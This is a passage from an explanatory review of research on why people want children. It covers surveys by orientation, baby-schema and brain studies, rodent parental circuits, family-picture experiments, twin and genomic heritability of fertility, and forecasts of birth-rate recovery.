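More than half of the gay and lesbian respondents wanted a child, so wanting a child does not require wanting the kind of sex that produces one. Some same-sex couples go through fertility treatment to become parents, which is stronger evidence of the wish than a survey answer. Among people who wanted children, the main orientation groups ranked their motives in the same order, with emotional reasons first.

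The asexual respondents provide an even more direct test because they lack sexual attraction, and three in ten of them still wanted a child. But this is far below the heterosexual figure, so the two desires may not be fully independent. Sexual attraction might contribute to the wish for a child, or it might make people more likely to find a partner they can imagine raising one with. Of the 22 people who felt no romantic attraction, only four wanted a child. This fits the British finding that valuing a partner is associated with both lust and care for children, although 22 people are too few to establish much.

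Practical obstacles could explain some of the differences between the groups. Respondents who were not heterosexual were more worried about hostile reactions, and some may have stopped wanting a child because they did not expect to be able to have one. The sample is also unlikely to be representative. About nine in ten Swiss people in their twenties without children want to become parents, compared with 65% of these respondents, partly because the respondents were aged 18 to 72 and most were not heterosexual. The percentages therefore don't reliably show how common the wish is among all gay or asexual people, but some respondents in each group did want a child.

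## Experiments and brain studies on responses to infants

People who say on a questionnaire that babies make them want a child may be wrong, or may notice babies more because they already want a child. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who sees a baby. These experiments and brain studies explain a good deal about how adults respond to infants, but far fewer studies have tested whether this response makes anyone want a child.

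### The features that attract care

In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a set of features, which he called the *Kindchenschema* or baby schema, makes people find a creature cute and want to look after it. The features include a large head with a domed forehead, big eyes set low in the face, chubby cheeks, short thick limbs and a soft, rounded body. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, point out that Lorenz judged these features by eye, without measuring them. Later researchers added the small nose and mouth.

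Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, tested the facial features with photographs of 17 babies. They used software to make two versions of each photograph, one with a rounder face, a higher forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, and one with the opposite changes. They kept the changes within the normal range for infants so that the faces still looked real.

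American students, aged 19 on average, then saw all 51 pictures for four seconds each. Sixty-two rated how cute each baby was, and another 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it. Both groups gave higher ratings to babies with exaggerated infant features than to those with reduced ones. Men and women did not differ reliably in how cute they found the babies, but women were keener to take care of babies with exaggerated features than unaltered ones, while men were about equally keen on both.

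It is unclear how much of this response people are born with. According to Kawaguchi and Waller, children aged three to six look longer at faces with exaggerated infant features, but by that age they have seen many dolls and cartoons. Babies of three and six months look longer at adults than at other babies. One study found that children preferred pictures of infants to pictures of adults by ages 7 to 10, while another found that this preference appeared at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. Nobody has tested whether the features on Lorenz's list attract care in other species.

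People also respond to these features in puppies, kittens and cars. The students' ratings measure how appealing they found the babies, so a student who gave every baby the top score might still not have wanted to become a parent.

### Reward in the brain

In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 women without children while showing them the same pictures. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, was more active the stronger the infant features were.

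Galiani and Sosa (2026), in *The Empathy Channel in Fertility*, take this as evidence that the response is typical of the human species and that women don't acquire it by becoming mothers. The second claim is reasonable, since none of these women had given birth. But all 16 had babysat or had a younger sibling, so they could have learned to enjoy babies from those experiences. Glocker and colleagues say their study cannot separate the effects of natural selection from those of culture. The finding has also been hard to repeat, at least in mothers. Kawaguchi and Waller cite two studies by another group in which mothers' brains responded no differently to faces with stronger infant features.

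Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018), in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, gave 23 women without children a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, breastfeeding and bonding. Infant faces activated several brain areas involved in reward, and this activity was related to how motivated the women said they were to care for infants. Activity in three of these areas was lower after oxytocin than after a placebo, although the researchers had predicted an increase. A dose of oxytocin therefore doesn't simply make infants more rewarding to everyone, though its effect may be different in mothers of newborns.

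### How the brain organises parental care

Most of what scientists know about the brain circuits for care comes from rodents. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes a network centred on the medial preoptic area, a small region of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. Female rats with damage there stop building nests, grooming pups and carrying them back to the nest, although they can still move and perceive normally. Researchers have found similar effects in mice, marmosets and sheep.

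Some of the neurons responsible for parental care in mice produce a molecule called galanin. In experiments reported in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, destroying these neurons severely impaired care in both sexes, and stimulating them stopped virgin males from attacking pups. Other neurons nearby promote such attacks. The neurons for care and those for aggression inhibit each other, so a mouse tends to either care for pups or attack them.

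Pregnancy shifts this balance towards care. In mice, the hormones oestradiol and progesterone make the galanin neurons respond more selectively to pups. If researchers delete the receptors for either hormone in these cells, females no longer become more parental during pregnancy. Prolactin, which supports milk production, also acts on the medial preoptic area. Mice without prolactin receptors there still produce milk but do not look after their pups.

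Animals can also learn to care for young without having been pregnant. A virgin female rat that spends enough time with pups gradually begins to retrieve and lick them, even if researchers have removed her ovaries. Males can change in the same way. Jamieson and Kohl conclude that mothers, fathers and helpers probably use the same basic circuit, which hormones and experience activate to different degrees.

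Human evidence is less direct, because researchers can't destroy or stimulate chosen cells in healthy people. Women's brains change in structure during pregnancy, and these changes correlate with hormone levels and with how attached mothers later are to their babies. Reward areas in a mother's brain often respond more strongly to her own infant than to an unfamiliar one.

Galiani and Sosa describe a 2014 study by Abraham and colleagues that included mothers, fathers who were secondary carers, and fathers in same-sex couples who were the main carers. All three groups showed activity in a brain network for parental care, and in fathers the connections within this network varied with their experience of caring for the child. These men had not been pregnant, and at least one father in a male couple usually has no genetic link to the child. The study suggests that adoptive parents' brains can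 adapt to care in much the same way, but it is only indirect evidence about people who adopt an older child.

Parental attachment thus has a well-developed biological basis. But these studies examined people who were pregnant or already had a child, so they cannot show why those people became parents.

### How far the circuits for sex overlap with those for care

According to *Reproductive function and behaviors*, the medial preoptic area is also critical for male sexual behaviour in rodents, whereas the ventromedial hypothalamus is essential for female sexual behaviour. Smells from a potential mate reach both regions through the amygdala, and smells from pups follow part of the same route. Some cells in the medial preoptic area contribute to mating, parenting and torpor, a state in which an animal saves energy by letting its body temperature fall.

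Ishii, Hashikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles*, tested how closely sex and care are related in female mice. They separated each female from a male with a wall that had a hole only she could fit through, so she could decide when to visit him. After the male ejaculated, she visited less often and stayed away longer, even if the researchers replaced him with a new male who was ready to mate.

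The researchers then labelled the cells in the medial preoptic area that were active after mating. Many had the same molecular markers as cells that control parenting. When the researchers later reactivated the labelled cells with a drug, the females again avoided males but did not begin to act like parents. Cells that share markers and lie in the same region can therefore affect sexual behavior and parenting separately.

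Hormones can have opposite effects on sexual behaviour and parenting. Androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, support sexual behaviour in males. Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, found that androgens also alter preoptic cells involved in parenting in a way that promotes aggression towards pups.

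*A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that virgin male mice often kill pups, but that males living with a pregnant female become less likely to do so during her pregnancy and stop once she has given birth. Male mice can therefore spare their own young without any idea of paternity, as in Dunsworth's account of gorillas.

Female mice also prepare for their young automatically. Progesterone promotes nest building during pregnancy, so a mouse can prepare for pups without imagining them. Mice therefore mate, prepare for their young and care for them without any known desire for offspring. Humans might still have such a desire, because they can imagine a child.

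### From caring for an infant to wanting one

One experiment with rats comes close to showing a desire for an infant that does not yet exist. Female rats will press a lever to get access to pups, and can press it more often than rats in the same kind of experiment press for cocaine. The rat is working for a pup that is not yet in front of her, but the pup already exists, she has learned what the lever does, and she gets the pup soon afterwards.

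A woman deciding whether to stop using contraception, by contrast, has to know that sex can lead to a baby, imagine a child who does not yet exist, and expect the child to be worth nine months of pregnancy and years of work. If she has no children, she has never experienced the reward of having one. Brain scans of women looking at babies are compatible both with Foster's theory and with a separate evolved desire for a child.

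Galiani and Sosa argue that evolution produced love for children as well as sexual desire because human infants depend on others for so long that sex alone would not keep them alive. This is a good explanation of parental attachment, but it doesn't explain a wish to conceive, since a parent who became devoted only at birth would protect the baby just as well.

Selection could have adjusted the timing of parental effort through care alone. Virgin female mice that have gone without food are more likely to neglect or attack pups, unless they are already used to pups. As the signalling hypothesis would predict, the mice respond to bad conditions, but they do so by changing how they treat existing pups.

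Wachter raises another difficulty for the signalling hypothesis. He observes that evolution seems to have shaped the human reproductive system to work whenever conditions minimally allow, perhaps because past environments were too unpredictable for automatic regulation to be useful. If the body does little to time births, we have less reason to expect that a feeling evolved to do so. But a feeling would be more flexible than a change in ovulation, because a woman can consider it and still decide not to act on it.

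### Experiments with pictures of families

The best evidence on whether responding to children can strengthen the desire to have them comes from the experiments that UBC publicised. S. Katherine Nelson-Coffey, of the University of the South in Tennessee, and Lisa Cavanaugh, of UBC's business school, ran four studies with 1,093 childless people aged 18 to 35. They randomly assigned participants to see pictures of parents with children or control pictures, then asked about their desire to have children. Because assignment was random, people who already wanted children should have been about equally common in each group.

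In one comparison, both groups saw advertisements, but the researchers had removed the child from those shown to the control group. This is a good control because it keeps the product and setting the same. However, removing the daughter from a picture of a father and daughter in a park also removes companionship, because the man is then alone. Some of the difference between the groups might therefore come from seeing people enjoy each other's company. A picture of two adult friends would have been a useful third condition.

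The size of the 22% difference between the groups in their desire for children depends on how the researchers score the answers. For example, if the average rose from 3 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, the increase would be 22%. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 6, the average would rise from 2 to 2.66, an increase of 33%.

Psychologists usually avoid this problem by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. In the invented example, the figure of 22% could reflect an effect of 0.66 standard deviations if the standard deviation were 1, but only 0.33 if it were 2. The first would be fairly large for a few pictures, and the second would be modest.

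In another study, one group saw happy families, one saw only the products, and one saw parents struggling with children who were crying, fighting or drawing on the walls. The happy pictures again strengthened the desire for children, but the unpleasant ones had little effect. Cavanaugh suggests that people without children may find bad behaviour funny because they don't have to deal with it.

This result helps to rule out the objection that participants who see happy families might guess what the researchers hope to find and say they want children to please them. If participants had been doing this, they should also have said they wanted children less after seeing the tantrums, but they did not.

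The result also suggests that seeing a child is not enough to strengthen the desire for children, since the unpleasant pictures contained children too and did not have that effect. Many of the happy pictures showed families drawing, having dinner or taking trips, so they also showed what parenthood might be like. They may have worked by arousing tenderness, by making family life look enjoyable, or by suggesting that conditions are good for having a child. Misplaced nurturance, social learning and the signalling hypothesis, respectively, can explain these effects.

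### What the experiments show about empathy

Nelson-Coffey and Cavanaugh favour the first explanation. In their account, the happy pictures increased empathic emotions such as tenderness, compassion and affection, and these emotions strengthened the desire for children. They tested this with mediation analysis, which divides the effect into two steps:

indirect effect = a × b

a is how much the pictures increase empathic emotions, and b is how much the desire for children rises with each extra point of those emotions among people who saw the same kind of picture. Suppose a is 1 point and b is 0.4, so the indirect effect is 0.4 points. If the pictures raised the desire for children by 0.5 points in total, the researchers would attribute four fifths of the effect to empathy.

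The evidence for the first step is strong, because participants were randomly assigned to the pictures they saw. The second step is weaker, because the amount of tenderness each person felt was not randomly assigned. Someone who has always loved children is likely to feel more tenderness at the pictures and also to want children more, which would make b larger than the real effect of tenderness on the wish for a child. A better test would change the emotion directly, for instance by asking half of the participants to imagine what the child is feeling and the other half to study the lighting in the photograph.

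Even so, these experiments do more than the brain studies to connect tenderness with the wish for a child. They measured the wish itself in people without children and changed it by changing what those people saw, as Foster's account would predict. But the averages don't show whose desire increased. The pictures may have strengthened a wish that most participants already had, without creating one in anybody who had none.

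### The Chinese study of baby videos

People see online videos of babies far more often than they see pictures of them in a laboratory. The Chinese study that Rotkirch cites linked these videos to a stronger desire for children. It combined a survey of 528 young people without children and interviews with 15. Some interviewees said that seeing happy families had gradually made them appreciate the benefits of having a child.

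Rotkirch's main doubt, that people who already like babies watch more of the videos, is especially serious on these platforms. The study identified automatic recommendations as one reason people watched. A woman who wants a baby may linger over one video, so the platform offers her more. She will then watch far more of them than someone with no interest in babies, even if they have no effect on her. The interviews are some evidence that the videos have an effect, but people who have grown keener on children may credit the videos with a change that would have happened anyway.

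To test whether seeing babies strengthens the desire for children, an experiment could add baby videos to some volunteers' feeds and puppy videos to others' for several months. Puppies are also cute, so if only the baby videos strengthened the desire, a general feeling of tenderness would not be enough to explain it.

People who watch videos of charming babies on social media may also read complaints there about the cost of raising children. Wei, Li and colleagues note in *Unpacking Discourses on Childbirth and Parenthood in Popular Social Media Platforms* that social media use is associated with a low desire for children. To learn what people encounter on these platforms, they collected 219,127 comments on 668 short videos about fertility and parenthood from China, Japan and South Korea.

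### Whether a stronger desire leads to births

In one of the picture experiments, the increase in desire was still present three days later. That is longer than a passing mood usually lasts, but couples commonly take months to decide to have a child and more months to conceive. Nelson-Coffey and Cavanaugh suggest that small increases could add up as people keep seeing such images. People might instead get used to them, as they do to most advertisements. The experiments did not test repeated exposure over months or measure births.

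Galiani and Sosa have tried to estimate the effect on birth rates using an economic model in which each baby makes the adults around it want children more, so a fall in births leads to a further fall. They calculate that a given rise in the cost of children reduces fertility by 17.4% without this effect and by 20.1% with it. The extra 2.7 points are about 13% of the total fall. With weaker or stronger versions of the effect, the share ranges from 3% to 33%.

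These figures show how much empathy could matter if the model is right, but they do not measure its actual influence. Galiani and Sosa chose the strength of the effect to be consistent with studies of births among relatives, friends and colleagues. Some of those studies found large effects. In Norway, people became more than twice as likely to have a first child at a given time after a sibling had one. But longing is only one possible reason for such effects, and if other reasons explain much of them, the model overstates the role of empathy.

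The timing of births among friends also raises doubts about how much a sudden feeling matters. In American data that Galiani and Sosa cite, a friend's baby has its strongest effect on a person's chance of having a child about two years after the baby's birth. Since pregnancy takes nine months, the extra conceptions would be most common when the friend's child is about 15 months old, after people have had plenty of time to see how the friend is coping. But someone who longed for a baby on first holding the newborn might also need a year to persuade a partner and conceive.

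Directly testing whether happy family pictures lead people to have babies would require a very large number of people. Suppose that 5% of adults without children have a baby in a given year, and that seeing such pictures for months would raise this to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group. An effect of that size would matter to a country's birth rate, but researchers would almost certainly miss it in an experiment with 1,093 people.

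## Genetic studies of family size and the wish for children

People who have seen the same pictures and the same babies can differ greatly in how much they want children, and part of the reason may be genetic. Most genetic studies count births, which are a poor measure of the wish for children because a couple who want three may be infertile and another couple may have a third by accident. In a few much smaller studies, researchers have asked people about the wish itself.

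### How twin studies estimate heritability

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. Mills and Tropf (2024), in *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, give the simplest formula for heritability:

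h² = 2(r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

Here r is the correlation between one twin's number of children and the other's. The formula doubles the difference because fraternal twins already share half of the relevant genes.

According to *The Biodemography of Fertility*, the correlation in family size among Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959 was about 0.30 for identical pairs and 0.13 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 0.34, so about a third of the variation in these Danes' family sizes was associated with genetic differences.

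The same correlations give an estimate of 2 × 0.13 − 0.30 = −0.04 for the share of variation due to what twins share by growing up together. A share can't be negative, so researchers treat it as zero. That leaves only genes to explain why identical twins resemble each other, so heritability equals their correlation of 0.30, which is the published estimate. The other 70% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, such as their partners, illnesses and luck, and from errors in the data.

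Twins may not be typical, however. Mothers who tend to release more than one egg are more likely to have fraternal twins. This tendency is partly inherited, and *Fertility rates across generations in twins and singletons* links it to higher natural fertility. Twin studies also leave out only children, who come from the smallest families.

A further problem is that people are more likely to have a child after a sibling has one. If identical twins stay in closer touch as adults than fraternal twins do, when one has a baby it may influence the other twin more. The formula would count this extra influence as genetic.

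### Number of children and age at first birth

In the studies that Mills and Tropf review, heritability ranges from 24% to 43% for women's number of children and from 24% to 28% for men's. The heritability of women's age at first birth ranges from almost zero in Danes born between 1931 and 1952 to 35% in British women born in the 1930s. Studies of American women also found no significant genetic effect on age at first birth. Finnish brothers resembled each other in age at first birth because of their shared upbringing, whereas for Finnish women the heritability was 26%.

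Such differences can arise even if all the studies are right, because heritability is a ratio that changes when the environment does. If genetic differences contribute 3 units of variation to family size and everything else contributes 7, heritability is 30%. If a war then keeps some couples apart for years and the other causes contribute 27 units, heritability falls to 10%, although the genes have the same effect as before.

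Researchers can also estimate heritability without twins, by testing whether, among thousands of unrelated people, those with slightly more similar DNA have more similar numbers of children. With this method, Mills, Tropf and others found that common genetic variants accounted for 15% of the variation in women's age at first birth and 10% in their number of children. The figures are lower than most twin estimates partly because the method misses rare variants.

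In a twin model from a Swedish study, genetic differences explained about 47% of the variation in childlessness, but the genes involved were partly different in men and women. If the main cause were an inherited wish for children that worked the same way in both sexes, the genes should largely be the same. Physical causes of infertility, such as endometriosis in women and sperm defects in men, would involve different genes.

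### Wanting children rather than having them

Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, came closer to measuring the wish for children by asking Danish twins how old they were when they first tried to conceive. That age reflects a decision and doesn't depend on whether the attempt succeeded.

Rodgers, Hunter and Kohler, in *Linking Fertility Expectations to Fertility Outcomes Biometrically*, used a long-running American survey that asked people aged about 21 how many children they expected to have. They compared the answers with the number of children the same people had by ages 47 to 55.

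| Measure | Sample | Heritability in men | Heritability in women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first attempt to conceive | Danish twins | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Number of children | Danish twins | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Number of children expected at 21 | American siblings and twins | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Number of children | American siblings and twins | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The Danish result is evidence that genes affect decisions about childbearing as well as the ability to conceive. But people may try for a baby early because they married early or left school early, so the age at which they first tried isn't a pure measure of how much they wanted one.

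The researchers also tested whether the same genes influence when people first try to have children and how many they have. They checked how well one twin's age at first attempt predicted the other twin's number of children. If the prediction is better for identical twins than for fraternal twins, some genes affect both. In the Danish data, only about 10% of the genetic variation in number of children was related to the genetic variation in age at first attempt.

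Twin studies could test whether the desire for a child is separate from sexual desire. If one twin's sexual desire predicted the other's wish for a child better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, the two desires would share some of their genetic causes. Age at first sex is heritable, but it depends on opportunity and upbringing as well as desire, so it would be a poor substitute for asking about desire directly.

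The American figures are less reliable than they look because the survey contained thousands of pairs of full siblings but only dozens of identical twins. Among women, the correlation in expected family size was 0.95 for identical twins and 0.12 for full siblings, who share as many genes as fraternal twins do. From these correlations, the twin formula gives a heritability of 166%, which is impossible. The estimate of 5% comes from a model fitted to all the pairs together, so the many ordinary siblings influenced it far more than the few twins did. An analysis of the same survey published in 2000, when the youngest respondents were still in their thirties, found expectations more heritable than births.

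Rodgers, Hunter and Kohler calculated that the genetic influences on expectations and births overlapped by 25% in men and 92% in women. The figure for women is less impressive because genetic differences accounted for only 5% of the variation in their expectations. Expecting children also isn't quite the same as wanting them, since a woman of 21 may expect to have three because her church and her boyfriend expect it.

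The most direct evidence comes from questionnaires about childbearing motivation, the disposition at the start of Miller's sequence. In 2000 David Pasta and Warren Miller estimated the heritability of scores on Miller's Childbearing Questionnaire, which has separate scales for positive and negative feelings about having children. *The Biodemography of Fertility* reports that scores on both scales were significantly heritable. Some people therefore seem to inherit a stronger inclination to want children, and others a stronger reluctance. But the inclination might be ordinary tenderness towards infants, as Foster proposed, or a general liking for company.

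Miller, Bard and colleagues (2010), in *Biodemographic modeling of the links between fertility motivation and fertility outcomes*, studied how people's wishes for children were linked to the births that followed. They used the same American survey, with attitudes measured between 1979 and 1982 and births counted in 2002. One set of genetic influences affected how many children people wanted, and through that, how soon they had their next child and how many they had in total. Another may have acted through attitudes to gender roles. They found no genetic variation in when people intended to have children.

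The lack of genetic variation in when Americans intended to have children seems to conflict with the Danish finding that age at first attempt is highly heritable, but the Americans were stating plans in their teens and early twenties, while the Danes were recalling what they had done. Neither result is evidence for or against the hypothesis that baby longing evolved to time births, because people who all inherited the same longing would still feel it at different times if their circumstances differed.

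### How much runs through education, personality and timing

Briley, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *What Explains the Heritability of Completed Fertility?*, tested whether the genetic influence on family size could be explained by other inherited traits, namely personality, cognitive ability, education, age at first marriage and age at first birth. They used 933 pairs of twins from the United States and 1,684 pairs of female twins from the United Kingdom.

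In both countries, these traits together accounted for all of the genetic variation in the number of children. Most of that variation was associated with the timing of marriage or first birth. Among the Americans, personality, ability and education accounted for 5% of the variation in family size directly and another 8% through timing, and timing by itself accounted for a further 17%. The corresponding British figures were 11%, 10% and 17%.

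These results don't rule out an inherited wish for children, because the researchers didn't measure that wish. Someone who strongly wants a family is likely to start earlier, so the effect of her wish would appear in the model as an effect of timing.

The way the researchers coded age at first birth also makes the result less surprising. Briley and colleagues assigned older participants without children an age at first birth, 50 for the Americans and 45 for the British women. Age at first birth therefore partly measured whether a person had any children at all, so it was bound to explain some of the variation in how many they had.

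The personality results slightly support Foster's account. Agreeable people tended to have more children, and this link was genetic. The American questionnaire measured agreeableness with words such as "warm", "caring" and "softhearted". However, the genetic link accounted for under 2% of the variation in family size among the Americans and 4% among the British women. Conscientious people tended to have fewer children, perhaps because they use contraception more carefully or spend longer preparing for parenthood.

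Education is hard to separate from childbearing even with DNA data. In *Genetics of 44 female and male reproductive traits*, Benónísdóttir, Straub and colleagues report a genetic correlation of 0.74 between women's education and their age at first birth, meaning that many of the same variants are associated with both. Staying in school can delay a first birth, but Icelandic women with more of the variants associated with education had children later even if they had left school after the compulsory ten years. The researchers who found this suggested that the variants partly affect how far ahead people plan.

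### Looking for the genes

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers often picked a gene that seemed likely to matter and tested whether people with different versions of it behaved differently. In 1999 Miller and colleagues reported that dopamine receptor genes were associated with the age at which people first had sex. They were also looking for genetic influences on childbearing motivation. These genes were plausible candidates because dopamine is involved in reward.

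Such candidate-gene studies have since lost credibility. According to Mills and Tropf, the samples were too small, the studies produced many false positives, and researchers disproportionately reported positive results.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 genetic variants, of which ten affect a trait, and each study has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. They will find about two of the ten. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, they will also get about 50 positive results from the 990 variants with no effect. If journals publish only the positive results, about 96% of the published findings will be false.

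Genome-wide studies test millions of variants across the genome in very large samples, rather than choosing a gene in advance. An association counts only if a result as strong would occur by chance less than once in 20 million tests. The first such study of reproductive behaviour, in 2016, found 12 regions associated with age at first birth or number of children.

*Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023), by Iain Mathieson and colleagues, used data from 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or childlessness. These regions are involved in the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis, age at first birth and age at menopause. Apart from age at first birth, these are mainly matters of reproductive biology. Some variants in the gene ARHGAP27 were associated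 with having more children but a shorter reproductive lifespan.

Another region, which contains the FADS genes, has been under selection for more than 10,000 years and apparently still is. Mikhailova (2023), in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, explains that these genes help the body make long-chain fatty acids from shorter ones. This function has no apparent link to wanting children.

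*Estimating direct and indirect genetic effects on offspring phenotypes* notes that several genes near the variants it links to family size were previously associated with age at first sex, number of sexual partners, education or risk-taking. A variant that makes people start having sex earlier or take more risks could lead to more births without affecting how much they want children.

Even a single gene is hard to classify as biological or motivational. ESR1, one of the genes associated with age at first sex, encodes an oestrogen receptor, and Benónísdóttir and colleagues also list associations with testosterone and age at first birth. Hormones act on both the reproductive organs and the brain, and in mice they help to trigger parental care. A variant in a hormone gene could therefore affect human motivation too, but its association with family size doesn't show that it does.

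Many of the genetic associations are also partly due to family background. Siblings receive different combinations of their parents' genes by chance, so comparing siblings removes most of the influence of class, region and upbringing. In these comparisons, the estimated effects shrank by 52% for age at first birth and 67% for number of children. A variant that seemed to add 0.03 children per person would add only about 0.01.

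Genetic effects on family size also differ between places and periods. Mills and Tropf describe a study of 35,062 people in six countries, which found that combining countries and generations hid about 40% of the genetic effects on education and age at first birth, and up to 75% of those on number of children. Combining them did not hide genetic effects on height. The result makes it unlikely that a few genes raise family size in much the same way everywhere. However, a gene that made people want children could affect births differently in different countries, for example because housing is cheaper in one of them.

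More recently, geneticists have found rarer variants with larger effects. Women with two copies of one variant in the gene CCDC201 go through menopause nine years earlier on average and tend to have fewer children. This variant clearly affects births by shortening a woman's fertile life.

Benónísdóttir and colleagues reviewed 159 genome-wide studies published up to early 2024. Their search terms included number of sexual partners, miscarriage and testosterone, but no measure of whether people want children. The 43 regions therefore don't show how many of the genes that affect family size do so by influencing people's motivation to have children. Researchers could address this more directly with a genome-wide study in which they ask several hundred thousand people, including some too young to have children, how much they want a child.

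### Why the variation still exists

The geneticist Ronald Fisher argued in 1930 that selection uses up genetic variation in fitness, because variants that lead to more surviving children spread until nearly everyone has them. The heritability of fitness should then be close to zero. The number of children people have is closely related to fitness, so many researchers assumed that this number had little heritability and didn't look for any until the 1990s. Miller and colleagues present their results as evidence against this assumption.

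Fisher's argument applies to a population in equilibrium, which several things can disturb. New mutations keep adding variation, and the best variant may differ from one period to another. Contraception may also have exposed differences that previously had no effect. If neither can control her fertility, a woman who wants two children and a woman who wants six may both have six. With reliable contraception, the first has two and the second has six, so any genetic difference behind their wishes now affects how many genes they pass on.

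The sociologist J. Richard Udry predicted in 1996 that genes would influence family size more where people had more choice. Danish records fit this prediction fairly well. The heritability of family size reached about 0.40 after the fall in births at the end of the nineteenth century, dropped almost to zero, and rose again in the second half of the twentieth century. A study of people born from 1810 to 1870 in Zeeland, a province of the Netherlands, compared 100,000 pairs of siblings and found a similar rise as birth rates began to fall. The rise was greatest among women in more urban areas or places with a liberal religious climate. In American twins, genetic influences on family size were trivial for those born from 1920 to 1935 but substantial for the next generation.

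Rodgers, Hunter and Kohler apply Udry's idea to the number of children people want. If they are right, selection on genetic differences in this wish was weak before contraception was common. This would help explain why the differences still exist, and would support Aarssen and Altman's view that women's preferences had little influence on their fertility for most of history.

But freedom of choice also lets other inherited traits affect family size. Women who forget their pills may have more children, and women with more career ambition may have fewer. The changes in heritability are consistent with contraception having exposed differences in the wish for children, but they would look much the same if it had exposed differences in forgetfulness and ambition.

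A desire for children can vary genetically and still have been favoured by natural selection. Fear varies genetically, although early humans with no fear at all would not have survived long. Selection may likewise have given nearly everyone some desire for children while leaving differences in its strength.

### How quickly selection could strengthen the wish

Animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how a trait will change from one generation to the next:

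R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole generation. R, the response, is the expected change in the trait's average from that generation to their children's.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people want one, two or three children, and that those who want more tend to have more, though fewer than they want.

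| Children wanted | Share of adults | Average number they have | Share of the next generation they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 2 | 33% |

These adults want 2 children on average and have 1.5. Weighted by how many children they produce, they want about 2.17, so S is 0.17. If the heritability of the wish is 0.3, then

R = 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05

The next generation will want 2.05 children on average. In this example, each additional child wanted leads to only half an additional birth, so the average family grows by 0.025 children. At that rate, the average would take 24 generations, or nearly 700 years, to rise from 1.5 children to 2.1, roughly the replacement level. If the heritability were 0.05, the American estimate for the number of children women expect, the same rise would take about 4,000 years.

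The equation predicts much faster change if the trait is the number of children itself. If one woman has one child and another has three, they average two children. But three of the four children have a mother with three, so the average child's mother has 2.5, which makes S 0.5. In general, S for family size is the variance divided by the mean, which here is 1 ÷ 2.

People in Briley and colleagues' American sample had an average of 2.09 children, with a standard deviation of 1.60, so the selection differential (S) is 1.60² ÷ 2.09, or about 1.22. Multiplying S by their heritability estimate of 0.28 gives an increase of about 0.34 children per generation. At that rate, a population could go from an average of 1.5 children to 2.1 in two generations.

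This faster calculation includes every inherited trait that leads to more births, such as good health, early marriage and carelessness with contraception. The desire for children might therefore change very little, even if selection raises birth rates quickly. The calculation also assumes that the twin estimate is accurate. The response is only 0.12 with the 10% estimate from the DNA of unrelated people.

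### Forecasts that birth rates will recover

Some researchers expect birth rates to recover because people from large families tend to have more children themselves. In 2014 the demographer Martin Kolk and two colleagues modelled this as an effect of upbringing and culture. In their model, the resemblance between parents and children makes fertility rise over time, unless new ways of life that lead to small families keep appearing. In 2019 Jason Collins and Lionel Page took a more explicitly evolutionary approach. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead treated fertility as heritable, and concluded that birth rates would rise and the world's population would grow larger than the UN expected.

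Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022 that the resemblance between parents and children does not by itself ensure long-term growth, which also depends on how many children the high-fertility group has and how many of them stay like their parents. If couples in this group have three surviving children on average and 60% of those children go on to have large families, each couple is replaced by only 1.8 people like them, and the group shrinks unless outsiders join it. If 80% did so, the figure would be 2.4 and the group would grow.

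The reply is arithmetically sound, whether children inherit the tendency through genes or upbringing. It doesn't rule out a recovery, because some group may have enough children and retain enough of them. But the forecasters need evidence that such a group exists and will keep its high fertility for many generations.

Recent American data give them only modest support. *American Fertility Still Runs in Families*, a post by Caplan, uses the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2022 to estimate how people's number of siblings relates to their number of children, controlling for age and year. Each additional sibling was associated with 0.073 more children in the surveys up to 1998 and 0.094 more in those from 2000 onwards. The resemblance between generations is therefore growing, but it is small compared with the general decline in fertility. Caplan notes that four years of the recent decline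 cancel the effect of one extra sibling.

Mills and Tropf describe a similar contrast. In Britain and the Netherlands, women with a genetic tendency to start having children earlier have had more of them, so the variants involved should be becoming more common. Yet women in most industrialised countries now have their first child four to five years later than women did in the 1970s. Education, work and contraception have changed behaviour far faster than selection could. Selection would also have to favour the same variants for many generations to have much effect, and a variant associated with large families in one period may not be in the next.

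If heritable traits eventually raise birth rates, wanting children may not be the most important of them. Mikhailova cites several studies in which people with a higher genetic risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had more children. Some of these people may have wanted large families, but others may have been more impulsive about sex or less careful with contraception. The desire for children would grow stronger over generations only if people had more children because they wanted them.

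## Studies of people who do not want children

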